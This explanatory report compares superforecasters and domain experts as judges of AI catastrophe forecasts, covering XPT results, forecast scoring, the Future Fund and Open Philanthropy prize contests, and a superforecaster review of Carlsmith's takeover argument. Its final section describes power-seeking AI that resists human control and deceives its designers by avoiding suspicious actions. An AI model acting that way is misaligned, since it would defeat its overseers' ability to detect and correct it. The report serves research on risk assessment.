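# Superforecasters and domain experts as judges of forecasts about AI and catastrophic risk

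## Why is a panel needed to judge forecasts of AI catastrophe?

Funders and researchers have turned to both superforecasters and domain experts for judgments about artificial intelligence (AI) and catastrophic risk. Superforecasters are people whom tournament organisers selected for unusually accurate probability forecasts, on questions that were usually settled within about two years. Domain experts are people who know the subject, such as AI research or biosecurity, whatever their forecasting record. The two groups disagree about AI. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

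Both figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', and the gap matters to funders. A project that cut the risk by a tenth would lower the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points on the experts' figure, but by only 0.038 points on the superforecasters'. Funders have to choose between projects now, long before anyone can check either figure.

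### Scoring a forecast

Some probabilities come from counting past events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States as 1 in 8 million, a frequency based on past deaths. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, so a 3% forecast of one is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim given what they know.

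Some writers, including Mill and Keynes, doubted that unique events can have probabilities. But people who avoid numbers end up using words, and vague words can be misunderstood, with harmful results. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he allegedly took this to mean better odds than they intended.

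A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known, and nobody can score the forecasts before then. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues use the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave this a 40% chance scores (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 if Assad stays and (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 if he goes. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time. Some tournaments add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles each score but doesn't change how forecasters rank.

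Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is 40% and says so, the expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Saying 20% instead raises it to 0.28, which is worse.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many questions, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 40% chance, about 40% of them happen. People tend to become calibrated through feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters as particularly well calibrated and links overconfidence to how often people learn whether they were right. Checking very small probabilities takes a great many questions. Among 1,000 comparable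 events, a true rate of 0.38% would produce about four and a true rate of 3% about thirty. Human extinction is a single case, so forecasts of it can't be checked this way.

### Why waiting does not settle the matter

If AI does cause extinction, nobody scores the forecasts. If it does not, the superforecasters will have been closer to the truth, but by very little. Their median gave survival a probability of 99.62%, and the experts' median gave it 97%. The usual way to compare two forecasts in the light of an outcome is to divide the probabilities they gave to it:

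0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

If the century ends without extinction, that outcome favours the superforecasters' lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.03. Someone who finds the two forecasts equally credible today would then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. The Brier scores would be 0.000014 for the lower forecast and 0.0009 for the higher one. It would take about 86 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts, all resolving with no extinction, to favour the superforecasters by a factor of ten.

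Extinction itself would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by a factor of about eight (3 / 0.38), but no one would be alive to use it.

Earlier deadlines help even less. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001% and the experts' was 0.02%, so if no extinction occurs by then, the result favours the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.0002. For 2050, with medians of 0.03% and 1.1%, the factor is about 1.01. FRI also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Survivors could still score those forecasts. The superforecasters' median for this happening by 2100 was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%. If it didn't happen, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.11, and if it did, the result would favour the experts by a factor of 5.6. This question is more informative, but a funder who waits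 for the disaster to happen has lost the chance to prevent it.

Questions that resolve sooner offer some indirect evidence of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would not have shown whether accuracy over three years carries over to eighty. Researchers have also tried using intersubjective accuracy, a measure of how well a person predicts other people's forecasts, as a substitute for the unknown outcomes. Hadshar concludes that "we won't know for many decades" which forecasts were more accurate.

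A panel can offer a funder the considered judgment of people the funder has some reason to trust, though it cannot settle whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are correct. The reason for trusting superforecasters is different from the reason for trusting domain experts.

### How someone comes to be a superforecaster or an expert

Superforecasters came out of a competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA funded five university teams to forecast world events, such as who would be Russia's next president and how the price of Brent crude oil would change. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* notes that the questions typically resolved within 12 months. Teams could use any methods, and the team with the lowest average Brier score won.

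The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a forecasting tournament with the Good Judgment Project, which gathered forecasts from thousands of volunteers. When Tetlock had earlier studied the predictions of political experts, he had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. The volunteers, by contrast, competed in an open contest with winners and losers. At the end of each year, the project put its most accurate 2% into teams together. In the second year there were five teams of twelve. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls these people "super forecasters".

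Among thousands of forecasters, some will do well by chance, but those who were merely lucky one year should fall back towards the average the next. The superforecasters did not, and the project won the tournament. This is good evidence of skill, though it does not isolate the skill of individuals, because the superforecasters also got able teammates and a flattering title, either of which might have improved their work. Tetlock and colleagues said they planned experiments to find out how well such people would have done without the title.

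It is less clear whether forecasting skill extends to questions about the distant future. According to Mellers and colleagues, the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a forecaster updated their beliefs. Frequent updating helps on a question that closes in nine months, with fresh news every week. Nobody has been able to test whether it helps on a question about 2100, where each piece of news is only weakly relevant to the answer. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

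No comparable contest certifies domain experts. For the XPT, two analysts independently sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements, according to a passage that a reader quotes beneath Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Most of the experts worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. These credentials show that a person knows the field, but not that their probabilities are any good. "AI expert" is also a loose category, since someone may know a great deal about training a model and little about how governments or armies would react to a dangerous one.

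### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Researchers have asked panels about different disasters under similar names. In the XPT a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), by contrast, describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity’s potential", with extinction as one example. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity’s long-term potential".

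In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves gives one reason not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will eventually go extinct, if only through the heat death of the universe, so under that definition an existential catastrophe would be certain, however long and well humanity had lived beforehand.

Broad definitions of existential catastrophe are hard to turn into forecasting questions, because people can disagree about whether humanity has lost its potential. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a stricter definition in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's follow-up to the tournament. They counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if, for at least a million years starting before 2100, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stayed below one million. This definition is precise,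 but nobody could confirm such a collapse until a million years had passed.

The same event can fall on different sides of these lines:

| Event caused by AI before 2100 | XPT catastrophe | XPT extinction | Existential catastrophe, Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of humanity dies within a year; the rest recover | Yes | No | No | No |
| Within a year only 4,000 people are left; their descendants rebuild over some centuries | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
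| Billions live on in a working economy, permanently without control of their future | No | No | No | Probably yes |

The last row is important because many arguments about AI concern loss of control, which need not kill anyone. A forecaster can consider extinction unlikely and loss of control likely. Mixing the definitions can also hide a disagreement. The experts' 3% for extinction looks close to the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe, but the groups differed by at least a factor of five on each question.

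### What a panel can be asked to do

Sometimes a panel is needed to supply a probability that other people can use in their own calculations. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, treats the XPT forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of future biological catastrophes, while warning that they are not necessarily correct and that the superforecasters and domain experts disagreed substantially.

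Anyone who uses these forecasts needs a rule for combining them into one. The median does this within a group, but the choice of rule makes a large difference when combining the two groups' medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%. Their plain average is 1.69%. The Good Judgment Project's most successful rule used log odds, the logarithm of the odds for an event against it, and averaging the medians' log odds gives about 1.1%. The project then adjusted its averages by an exponent estimated from data, but there are no resolved cases of AI extinction from which to estimate one.

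Researchers can also use a panel to test whether informed people can persuade each other. In such a test, how much their credences move matters more than the final figure. The XPT was partly a test of this kind and rewarded persuasive arguments, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 22 people who were far apart on AI risk and had them look for cruxes, questions whose answers would shift someone's credence in the larger claim. Agreement at the end of such an exercise would not prove the agreed figure right, since people also defer to confident speakers or to the majority. If people still disagree after they understand each other's arguments, simple ignorance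 becomes a less likely explanation for the disagreement.

Judging arguments for a prize is a different task from forecasting. The judges read essays that argue for a higher or lower probability and decide which deserve money. A good judge may reward an essay while rejecting its conclusion, and a forecasting record is not direct evidence of skill at assessing arguments. A judge's initial estimate can also interfere. Hadshar lists an estimate of 5.8% by 2070 for the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder that offered prizes for arguments about AI. This is the probability of extinction, or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, through loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work. The lower threshold for a prize came to 1.4% on the same scale. A judge near the superforecasters' median in the XPT would start below that threshold,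 and a judge near the experts' median would start above it, though the comparison is rough because the XPT asked about extinction alone and by a later date.

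## How did the AI risk prize contests choose and instruct their judges?

The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and AI was one of its main concerns. On 23 September 2022 it offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its views about AI or informed a panel of superforecasters. In the announcement, Nick Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgment calls that other people had not examined closely enough. The fund wanted to find out quickly whether worry about AI was "a misguided sideshow" or AI deserved even more attention, because the answer would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. It also wanted to test whether large prizes were a good way to do philanthropy.

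The fund published its credences in three propositions, along with the credences that would significantly change its thinking:

| Proposition | Starting credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
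| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

AGI here meant AI with as profound an effect on the world as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. An analysis that moved one of these credences to a threshold would win $500,000. Moving the 15% or the 20% below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The other prizes had no threshold. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 for each of the three analyses that most informed it and $15,000 for each of the next three to ten.

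The starting credences were Beckstead's own, which he described as betting odds he would consider fair. One commenter thought it odd to tie such a large prize to one person's views instead of looking for arguments that would persuade many people.

### The Future Fund's lay jury

The fund kept the final decision for itself. Beckstead wrote that the fund did not expect others to treat its judgments as authoritative, but would learn the most by working with its own probabilities. This makes sense for a funder that wants to improve its own spending. But the people judging the entries had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk, and Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether such people would admit a mistake.

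To reassure entrants, the fund planned to have superforecasters independently review some of the entries. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, would pick the superforecasters, who would look for entrants who had not won a prize but would have if the superforecasters had run the contest. If they thought such an entrant deserved $500,000 or more, the fund would pay at least $200,000, to at most one entrant for each of the three propositions. It would also award extra smaller prizes on the superforecasters' recommendation. The superforecasters could therefore add winners but not remove any, and an entry they considered worth $1.5 million might earn only $200,000.

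Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had superior records only on shorter-term events, and he did not claim that they could foresee the coming century. He called them "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people". Jurors in a criminal trial have no stake in the verdict, and they don't need to know forensic science because witnesses explain it to them. The fund hoped that people who were confident in their arguments but distrusted the fund would trust this jury enough to enter. That is mainly an argument for impartial judges. Other careful people with no stake in AI funding might have judged equally well, though a forecasting record is at least public evidence of calibration.

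Domain experts had no panel of their own, and in the jury comparison their role would have been to give evidence. But Beckstead wrote that it could be "pretty persuasive" if a group of technical experts reached very different conclusions and explained them, especially if they were comfortable with subjective probabilities.

It is unclear how the superforecasters would have applied the fund's test. Beckstead wrote that an entry might qualify by sufficiently shifting their credences, but he didn't say what those credences were or how large a shift was required. If a superforecaster's credence was already below the 7% threshold, an excellent argument that the risk is low would only confirm an existing view. The panel would have needed its own thresholds, or an instruction to imagine starting from the fund's credences.

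The superforecasters would also have seen only entries with many upvotes or nominations, so a good entry that attracted little attention might never have reached them. Most entrants were to post their work on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, websites where people who worry about AI risk are heavily represented. The fund did not plan to read every entry itself either. One commenter defended upvotes as a way to sort hundreds of submissions, and another replied that the experts on those websites already shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic. A third pointed to a recent contest run by another funder, where half the winners had attracted almost no attention on the forum.

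Readers also disagreed about the panel. Some saw it as a credible sign of good faith, but one doubted that anyone is predictably good at reasoning under uncertainty in a field where they have no expertise. Another suggested putting a superforecaster who was less worried about AI on the main panel.

None of these arrangements was used. FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, before the contest's 23 December deadline. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. The superforecaster panel appears never to have ruled on an entry. In a separate exercise, Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed an argument for AI takeover at the fund's instigation.

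### Open Philanthropy's staff panel

Another large funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), decided to run a new contest so that entrants' work would not go to waste. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest at Open Philanthropy, explained in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022) that it would have less money and different judges.

Open Philanthropy (2023) opened its contest in March 2023, offering six prizes worth $225,000 in total. Entrants had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy's own people judged the entries, and no superforecaster panel checked their work.

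An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate, with no set threshold to cross, or by changing the shape of the judge's probability distribution. For example, a judge might keep the same chance of AGI by 2043 but move much of that probability into the next ten years, which could call for a different strategy. An essay could also win without changing any estimate, by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux that showed what research to do next.

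Open Philanthropy drew its judges from its Longtermism and Global Health and Wellbeing teams, and kept them anonymous so that entrants would not aim their essays at one person's beliefs. It published the range of the judges' credences, which ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. With a tenfold spread on the second question, the same essay could contradict one judge's view and support another's. This made the contest less dependent on one person's initial beliefs than the Future Fund's had been, though all the judges still came from one organisation.

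Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* set out three rounds of judging. In the first, one or two judges would read every essay without knowing who wrote it and check that it was a good-faith entry. The essay could not be plagiarized, and it had to show that the entrant had read the relevant academic literature and engaged critically with it. Between one and four judges would then choose at least 24 finalists, and between one and eight would choose the winners. Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy committed to reading every entry, regardless of its popularity.

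In the later rounds, judges gave each essay up to ten points on each of two criteria. How much it uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs carried 67% of the weight, and how much it clarified the underlying concepts carried 33%. An essay that scored five for changing beliefs and zero for clarifying concepts would therefore get 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 points, narrowly beating one that scored zero for changing beliefs and ten for clarifying concepts, which would get 0.33 × 10 = 3.3.

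Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and named six winners in September 2023 (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years and another arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a feared point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly increase but its good behaviour does not keep up. A second-prize essay put the chance that AI would become deceptive by default below 1%. Ted Sanders, who had also entered, expected three winning essays on risk and three on the date of AGI, but counted five on risk and one on the date.

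Open Philanthropy also gave FRI $75,000, outside the contest, for its report on the XPT, which studied what superforecasters and experts believed. This was the largest single award. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended grants of $6.3 million for FRI's later research.

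The judges sometimes gave prizes to essays that argued clearly for conclusions they rejected. When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft replied that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He thought it unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, since the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the judges' views. He also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Open Philanthropy published no before-and-after credences, so outsiders cannot tell which essays changed which judges' views, or by how much. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained that readers could not tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected.

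### Should the judges have come from outside?

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's first notice hoped for judges from outside effective altruism, a movement both funders were close to, in case its members were hearing mainly from each other. When the contest opened, the philosopher David Thorstad made a similar request in a comment on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). He wrote that effective altruists hold strong and unusual views about AI, and that a panel more representative of the field would make the contest more credible.

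Schukraft replied that he too worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as Open Philanthropy's staff, and feared that the judges might miss an excellent point if it was written in an unfamiliar style. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges, but it wanted to use the essays to update its own thinking, and "it's harder for an outside judge to represent our point of view". He added that he was involved in an adversarial collaboration with people who disagreed about AI risk, and hoped it would produce an agreed set of cruxes.

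Another commenter, Larks, imagined a social conservative on the panel. An essay might win by appealing to her with arguments that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing, and Open Philanthropy would then have learned nothing. Thorstad answered that arguments can be compelling to Open Philanthropy without being compelling in themselves, and that deliberation among like-minded people tends to produce polarisation and groupthink. David Mathers suggested that a funder could commit to acting on the judgment of a diverse group, so that it would matter less whether its own staff found an argument persuasive.

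When asked what he would prefer, Thorstad described an ordinary scientific prize. The funder would supply at most one or two of the judges. Most of the others would be scientists, other academics and people from industry, perhaps with a few policymakers. Most judges would be experts in the subject and a few would be generalists. Thorstad did not ask the experts to show a forecasting record. Entrants would get at least six months for original research.

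The two sides wanted the contest to do different things. If a funder will act on its own credences regardless, Larks is right that only its own staff can report whether an essay has changed them. But those staff cannot provide independent evidence that the change was an improvement. The Future Fund tried to get some of both kinds of evidence by adding outsiders who could reward an argument the insiders had missed. Open Philanthropy dropped the outsiders, even though Schukraft had identified the failure they might have caught.

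### Paying people to change a judge's mind

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but nobody knew the outcome here, so these contests rewarded entrants for changing a judge's mind. If the judge is well informed and hard to mislead, good evidence will usually be the best way to win. But if the Future Fund's 15% was about right, an honest entrant who reached that conclusion could win at most a $200,000 reference prize, while someone with an ingenious but mistaken argument for 6% could win $500,000.

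One commenter on Beckstead's announcement thought that so much money could bias people's beliefs through motivated reasoning, and suggested that entrants work out their own beliefs before looking at the contest and only then check whether they disagreed with the fund. Another found a loophole in the wording about loss of control. If a nuclear war happened for ordinary reasons while AGI supplied some of the military intelligence, an entrant could claim that AGI had caused the catastrophe. The commenter cheerfully threatened to submit arguments that were "technically responsive but not really what you want".

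One entrant in the Future Fund's contest, writing as porby in the comments on Schukraft's first notice, said that he would almost certainly not have written his essay without a prize or some other payment. But he had noticed that another contest gave him a reason to conceal information so that his entry would look more original, though he published the information anyway.

#### Large changes and small ones

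Beckstead said the Future Fund paid for large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. The fund also thought that people attempted them less often and that their expected benefit was higher. The point about recognition has some merit, since a small change is hard to distinguish from a judge's passing mood.

However, to win the same prize, an entrant needed stronger evidence to argue that the risk was high than to argue that it was low. The strength of evidence can be measured by how much it changes the odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 15% means odds of 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176. An entry had to divide those odds by 2.3 to reach 7%, but multiply them by 3.1 to reach 35%. The gap was wider for the $1.5 million prize, where an entry had to divide the odds by 5.7 to reach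 3% but multiply them by 17 to reach 75%. One commenter also suspected that psychological and cultural biases would make judges resist very high probabilities of disaster, regardless of the argument's logic.

Thresholds also create a problem when several entries each help change a judge's forecast. Suppose entry A moves a judge from 15% to 11%, and entry B then moves the same judge from 11% to 7%. If the fund pays only the entry that crosses the threshold, B receives $500,000 and A receives nothing, although B could not have crossed it alone. The fund's rules let it give partial credit to each entry, at its discretion, if several together triggered a prize.

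It did not specify how to divide the money. Each entry moved the judge four percentage points, which suggests $250,000 each. But a four-point change from 11% takes stronger evidence than a four-point change from 15%. One commenter proposed paying a fixed amount per bit, where one bit is enough evidence to double or halve the odds. A supplied 0.51 bits and B supplied 0.72, so on that measure the same $500,000 would divide as follows:

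| Way of dividing $500,000 | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever crosses the threshold | $0 | $500,000 |
| Equal pay per percentage point | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Equal pay per bit | $209,000 | $291,000 |

The order in which the judge reads the entries also matters. If the judge read B first, and each entry had the same effect on the odds as before, B would lower the credence from 15% to 9.7% and A would then lower it to 7%. In this order, A crosses the threshold. Equal pay per percentage point would give about $331,000 to B and $169,000 to A. Payment per bit gives the same result in either order.

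The commenter gave other reasons for payment per bit. Two entries might move the judge in opposite directions and cancel out, leaving neither author paid even though the judge is better informed. Someone with evidence on both sides has a reason to publish only one side. Most people would also rather have a tenth of a large prize for certain than a one-in-ten chance of all of it.

A commenter on the forum pointed out that small changes in a funder's probabilities may be worth much less than their size suggests. A funder who thinks AGI is equally likely to come soon or late might split its budget equally between the two cases. If an essay persuades it that "soon" is 51% likely, it moves 1% of its budget, and that money does only slightly more good than before. A change to 60% moves ten times as much money, and each dollar gains about ten times as much, so the benefit is about 100 times as large.

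This can be calculated exactly on the reply's assumption that the good done by spending in each case rises with the logarithm of the amount. If a funder's credence moves from *q* to *p*, and it moves its budget to match, the expected gain by its new lights is

*p* ln(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)).

For a move from 50% to 51% this comes to 0.0002, and for a move from 50% to 60% it comes to 0.0201. Payment per bit would therefore overpay small changes if the funder cares only about its immediate decisions. According to the same reply, though, information might be worth buying for later decisions, and the fund could set the total award by the total change before dividing it among the entries. That would keep the fund's preference for large changes while addressing the unfairness to A. Beckstead's announcement gave reasons for rewarding large changes but no rule for dividing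 the credit.

#### Challenge and confirmation

The fund accepted that its prizes encouraged people to disagree with it. Beckstead wrote that this was hard to avoid because information has to change beliefs to change decisions. One commenter disputed this, arguing that a funder that becomes more confident in its current credence may decide to give more money now, since it no longer expects to learn much by waiting. The fund could therefore have paid for work that made its views more resilient. The organisers replied that such a prize would be hard to explain simply, and that their own views would become more robust mainly through seeing the best arguments for quite different ones.

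That reply depends on someone also examining the challenges. In Open Philanthropy's contest, several readers thought the winning essay on financial markets had a plain flaw. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal but had not thought to enter it, which he regretted when the essay won $50,000. Sanders defended the essay, arguing that investors have strong financial reasons to be right, so their indifference to AGI is at least some evidence. Neither contest had a formal process for such exchanges. Michael Cohen had proposed one in a comment on Schukraft's first notice, in which anonymous reviewers would send their reviews to the authors, read the authors' rebuttals and then revise their assessments.

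Some useful challenges didn't fit the questions. An essay might have shown that AI risk is high but that money can do little about it, or that another danger deserves the money more. Either finding would matter to a funder without necessarily changing the probability of AGI or of catastrophe. The Future Fund's organisers replied to such complaints that the prize was an experiment, and that they had started with something they could communicate and judge relatively cleanly.

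#### Unknown cruxes

Changing someone's mind efficiently requires knowing what their view depends on. A commenter on the Future Fund's announcement started writing a case for higher risk but got stuck because "I don't know what your cruxes are". The commenter had probably read the same arguments as the fund, so their disagreement had to come from some other belief, which the commenter could not identify.

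The organisers answered by pointing to Beckstead's remarks on Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had broken the argument for AI catastrophe into premises and given each a probability. Beckstead found these estimates reasonable, though he thought the final figure might be somewhat low. An entrant could argue that particular premises deserved different probabilities, or propose a better set of premises. This answer helped entrants address the size of the risk, but it helped less with the date of AGI, where Beckstead described his estimate as a blend of several intuitive models.

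Another commenter asked why experts' existing criticism had not had more effect. Open Philanthropy had commissioned academics to review reports that the fund relied on. One report considered whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, and the economist Dietrich Vollrath had called the probability "Like 0% low". The commenter argued that sceptical experts would not spend weeks on an entry without evidence that the fund's views could change. The report's author replied that he had answered each review, and that the reviews were more favourable overall than the quotations suggested.

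Open Philanthropy usefully let entrants win by finding a crux, a premise on which a judge's view depends. But its panel was anonymous, which made cruxes harder to find in advance. An entrant who knows which premise a judge doubts can address it directly, and can also flatter the judge by echoing their other beliefs. Open Philanthropy tried to compromise by telling entrants that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views.

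### Other judged contests

AI Impacts, a research group, later held an essay competition on a related subject, the automation of wisdom and philosophy. It awarded $25,000, including a top prize of $7,000 for Rudolf Laine, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts awards $25k for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy*, a machine-written news summary. The judges, whom the summary does not identify, commented on the essays. The competition does not test the incentives described above, because the entrants were not trying to change anyone's probability of catastrophe.

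The dispute about the origin of Covid-19 is a closer comparison, because hired judges and superforecasters considered the same question. Saar Wilf, whose company Rootclaim assigns probabilities to disputed claims, bet $100,000 that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and Peter Miller, a programmer, took the other side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, they advertised online for judges and agreed on two with relevant training, Will van Treuren in bacteriology and immunology and Eric Stansifer in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work and could question both sides over three long sessions. Both judges decided in favor of a natural origin. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that they had in effect averaged the two sides' numbers, which helped Miller because his were more extreme. In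 Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), 54 superforecasters collectively gave a natural origin 74% and a research accident 25%. Their figure for a natural origin had dropped from 73% to 67% after the client sent questions and readings, and then recovered. After ten weeks of discussion, ten of them still thought an accident most likely, a minority view that would not have shown in a simple verdict. The panel's readings included Wilf's account of the debate result, so its forecast was not independent of the debate. Several members were scientists or medical professionals with knowledge of virology and epidemiology, so it was not purely a lay jury. A survey of domain experts also found a natural origin most likely, as DanielFilan reported in *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak* (2024). The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the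 origin of the virus is still in dispute, so nobody can yet score any of these judges.

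## What did superforecasters conclude when they reviewed the argument for AI takeover?

In the separate review that the Future Fund had prompted, Good Judgment's superforecasters considered a report by Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose premises Beckstead had recommended to entrants. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 raising this to more than 10%. The superforecasters' final estimate was 1%.

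No prize depended on the superforecasters' view. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the funding with a $231,000 contract that also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive and whether it would ruin humanity's prospects.

Good Judgment ran the review from August to October 2022 with 21 superforecasters, ten of whom had expertise in AI. Each superforecaster first answered alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the 21 worked as a team, challenged each other and revised their forecasts. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

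### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do.

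Power helps with almost any objective, so he expects such systems to have a reason to seek it by default. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a system that escaped human control would also have a reason to resist attempts to regain it.

He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
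|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
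| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The third premise depends partly on deception. As Garfinkel summarises the reasoning in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a power-seeking system could probably predict which actions would make its designers suspicious and avoid those actions. The designers might then be unable to tell it from a harmless system by watching its behaviour.

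Multiplying each column gives the probability that all six premises are true:

Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Superforecasters: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.2%

The superforecasters also estimated the overall probability directly. The resulting figure, 1%, is about five times the product of their medians.

### Where the superforecasters and Carlsmith parted

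The superforecasters' overall estimate was lower than Carlsmith's because they were far less worried about what happens after people have started building dangerous systems. Their probabilities for the last three premises, which cover that stage, multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. For the first three premises, theirs multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Combining their first three figures with his last three gives about 10%, while combining his first three with their last three gives about 0.1%.

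The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether humanity would permanently lose power after AI had caused serious damage. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose objectives lead it to act in ways its designers did not intend, does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. The results are close, at 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. But if that damage happens, Carlsmith puts the chance that humanity goes on to lose power permanently at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. If they had accepted his 40% and kept their other figures, their probability for the whole argument would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%.

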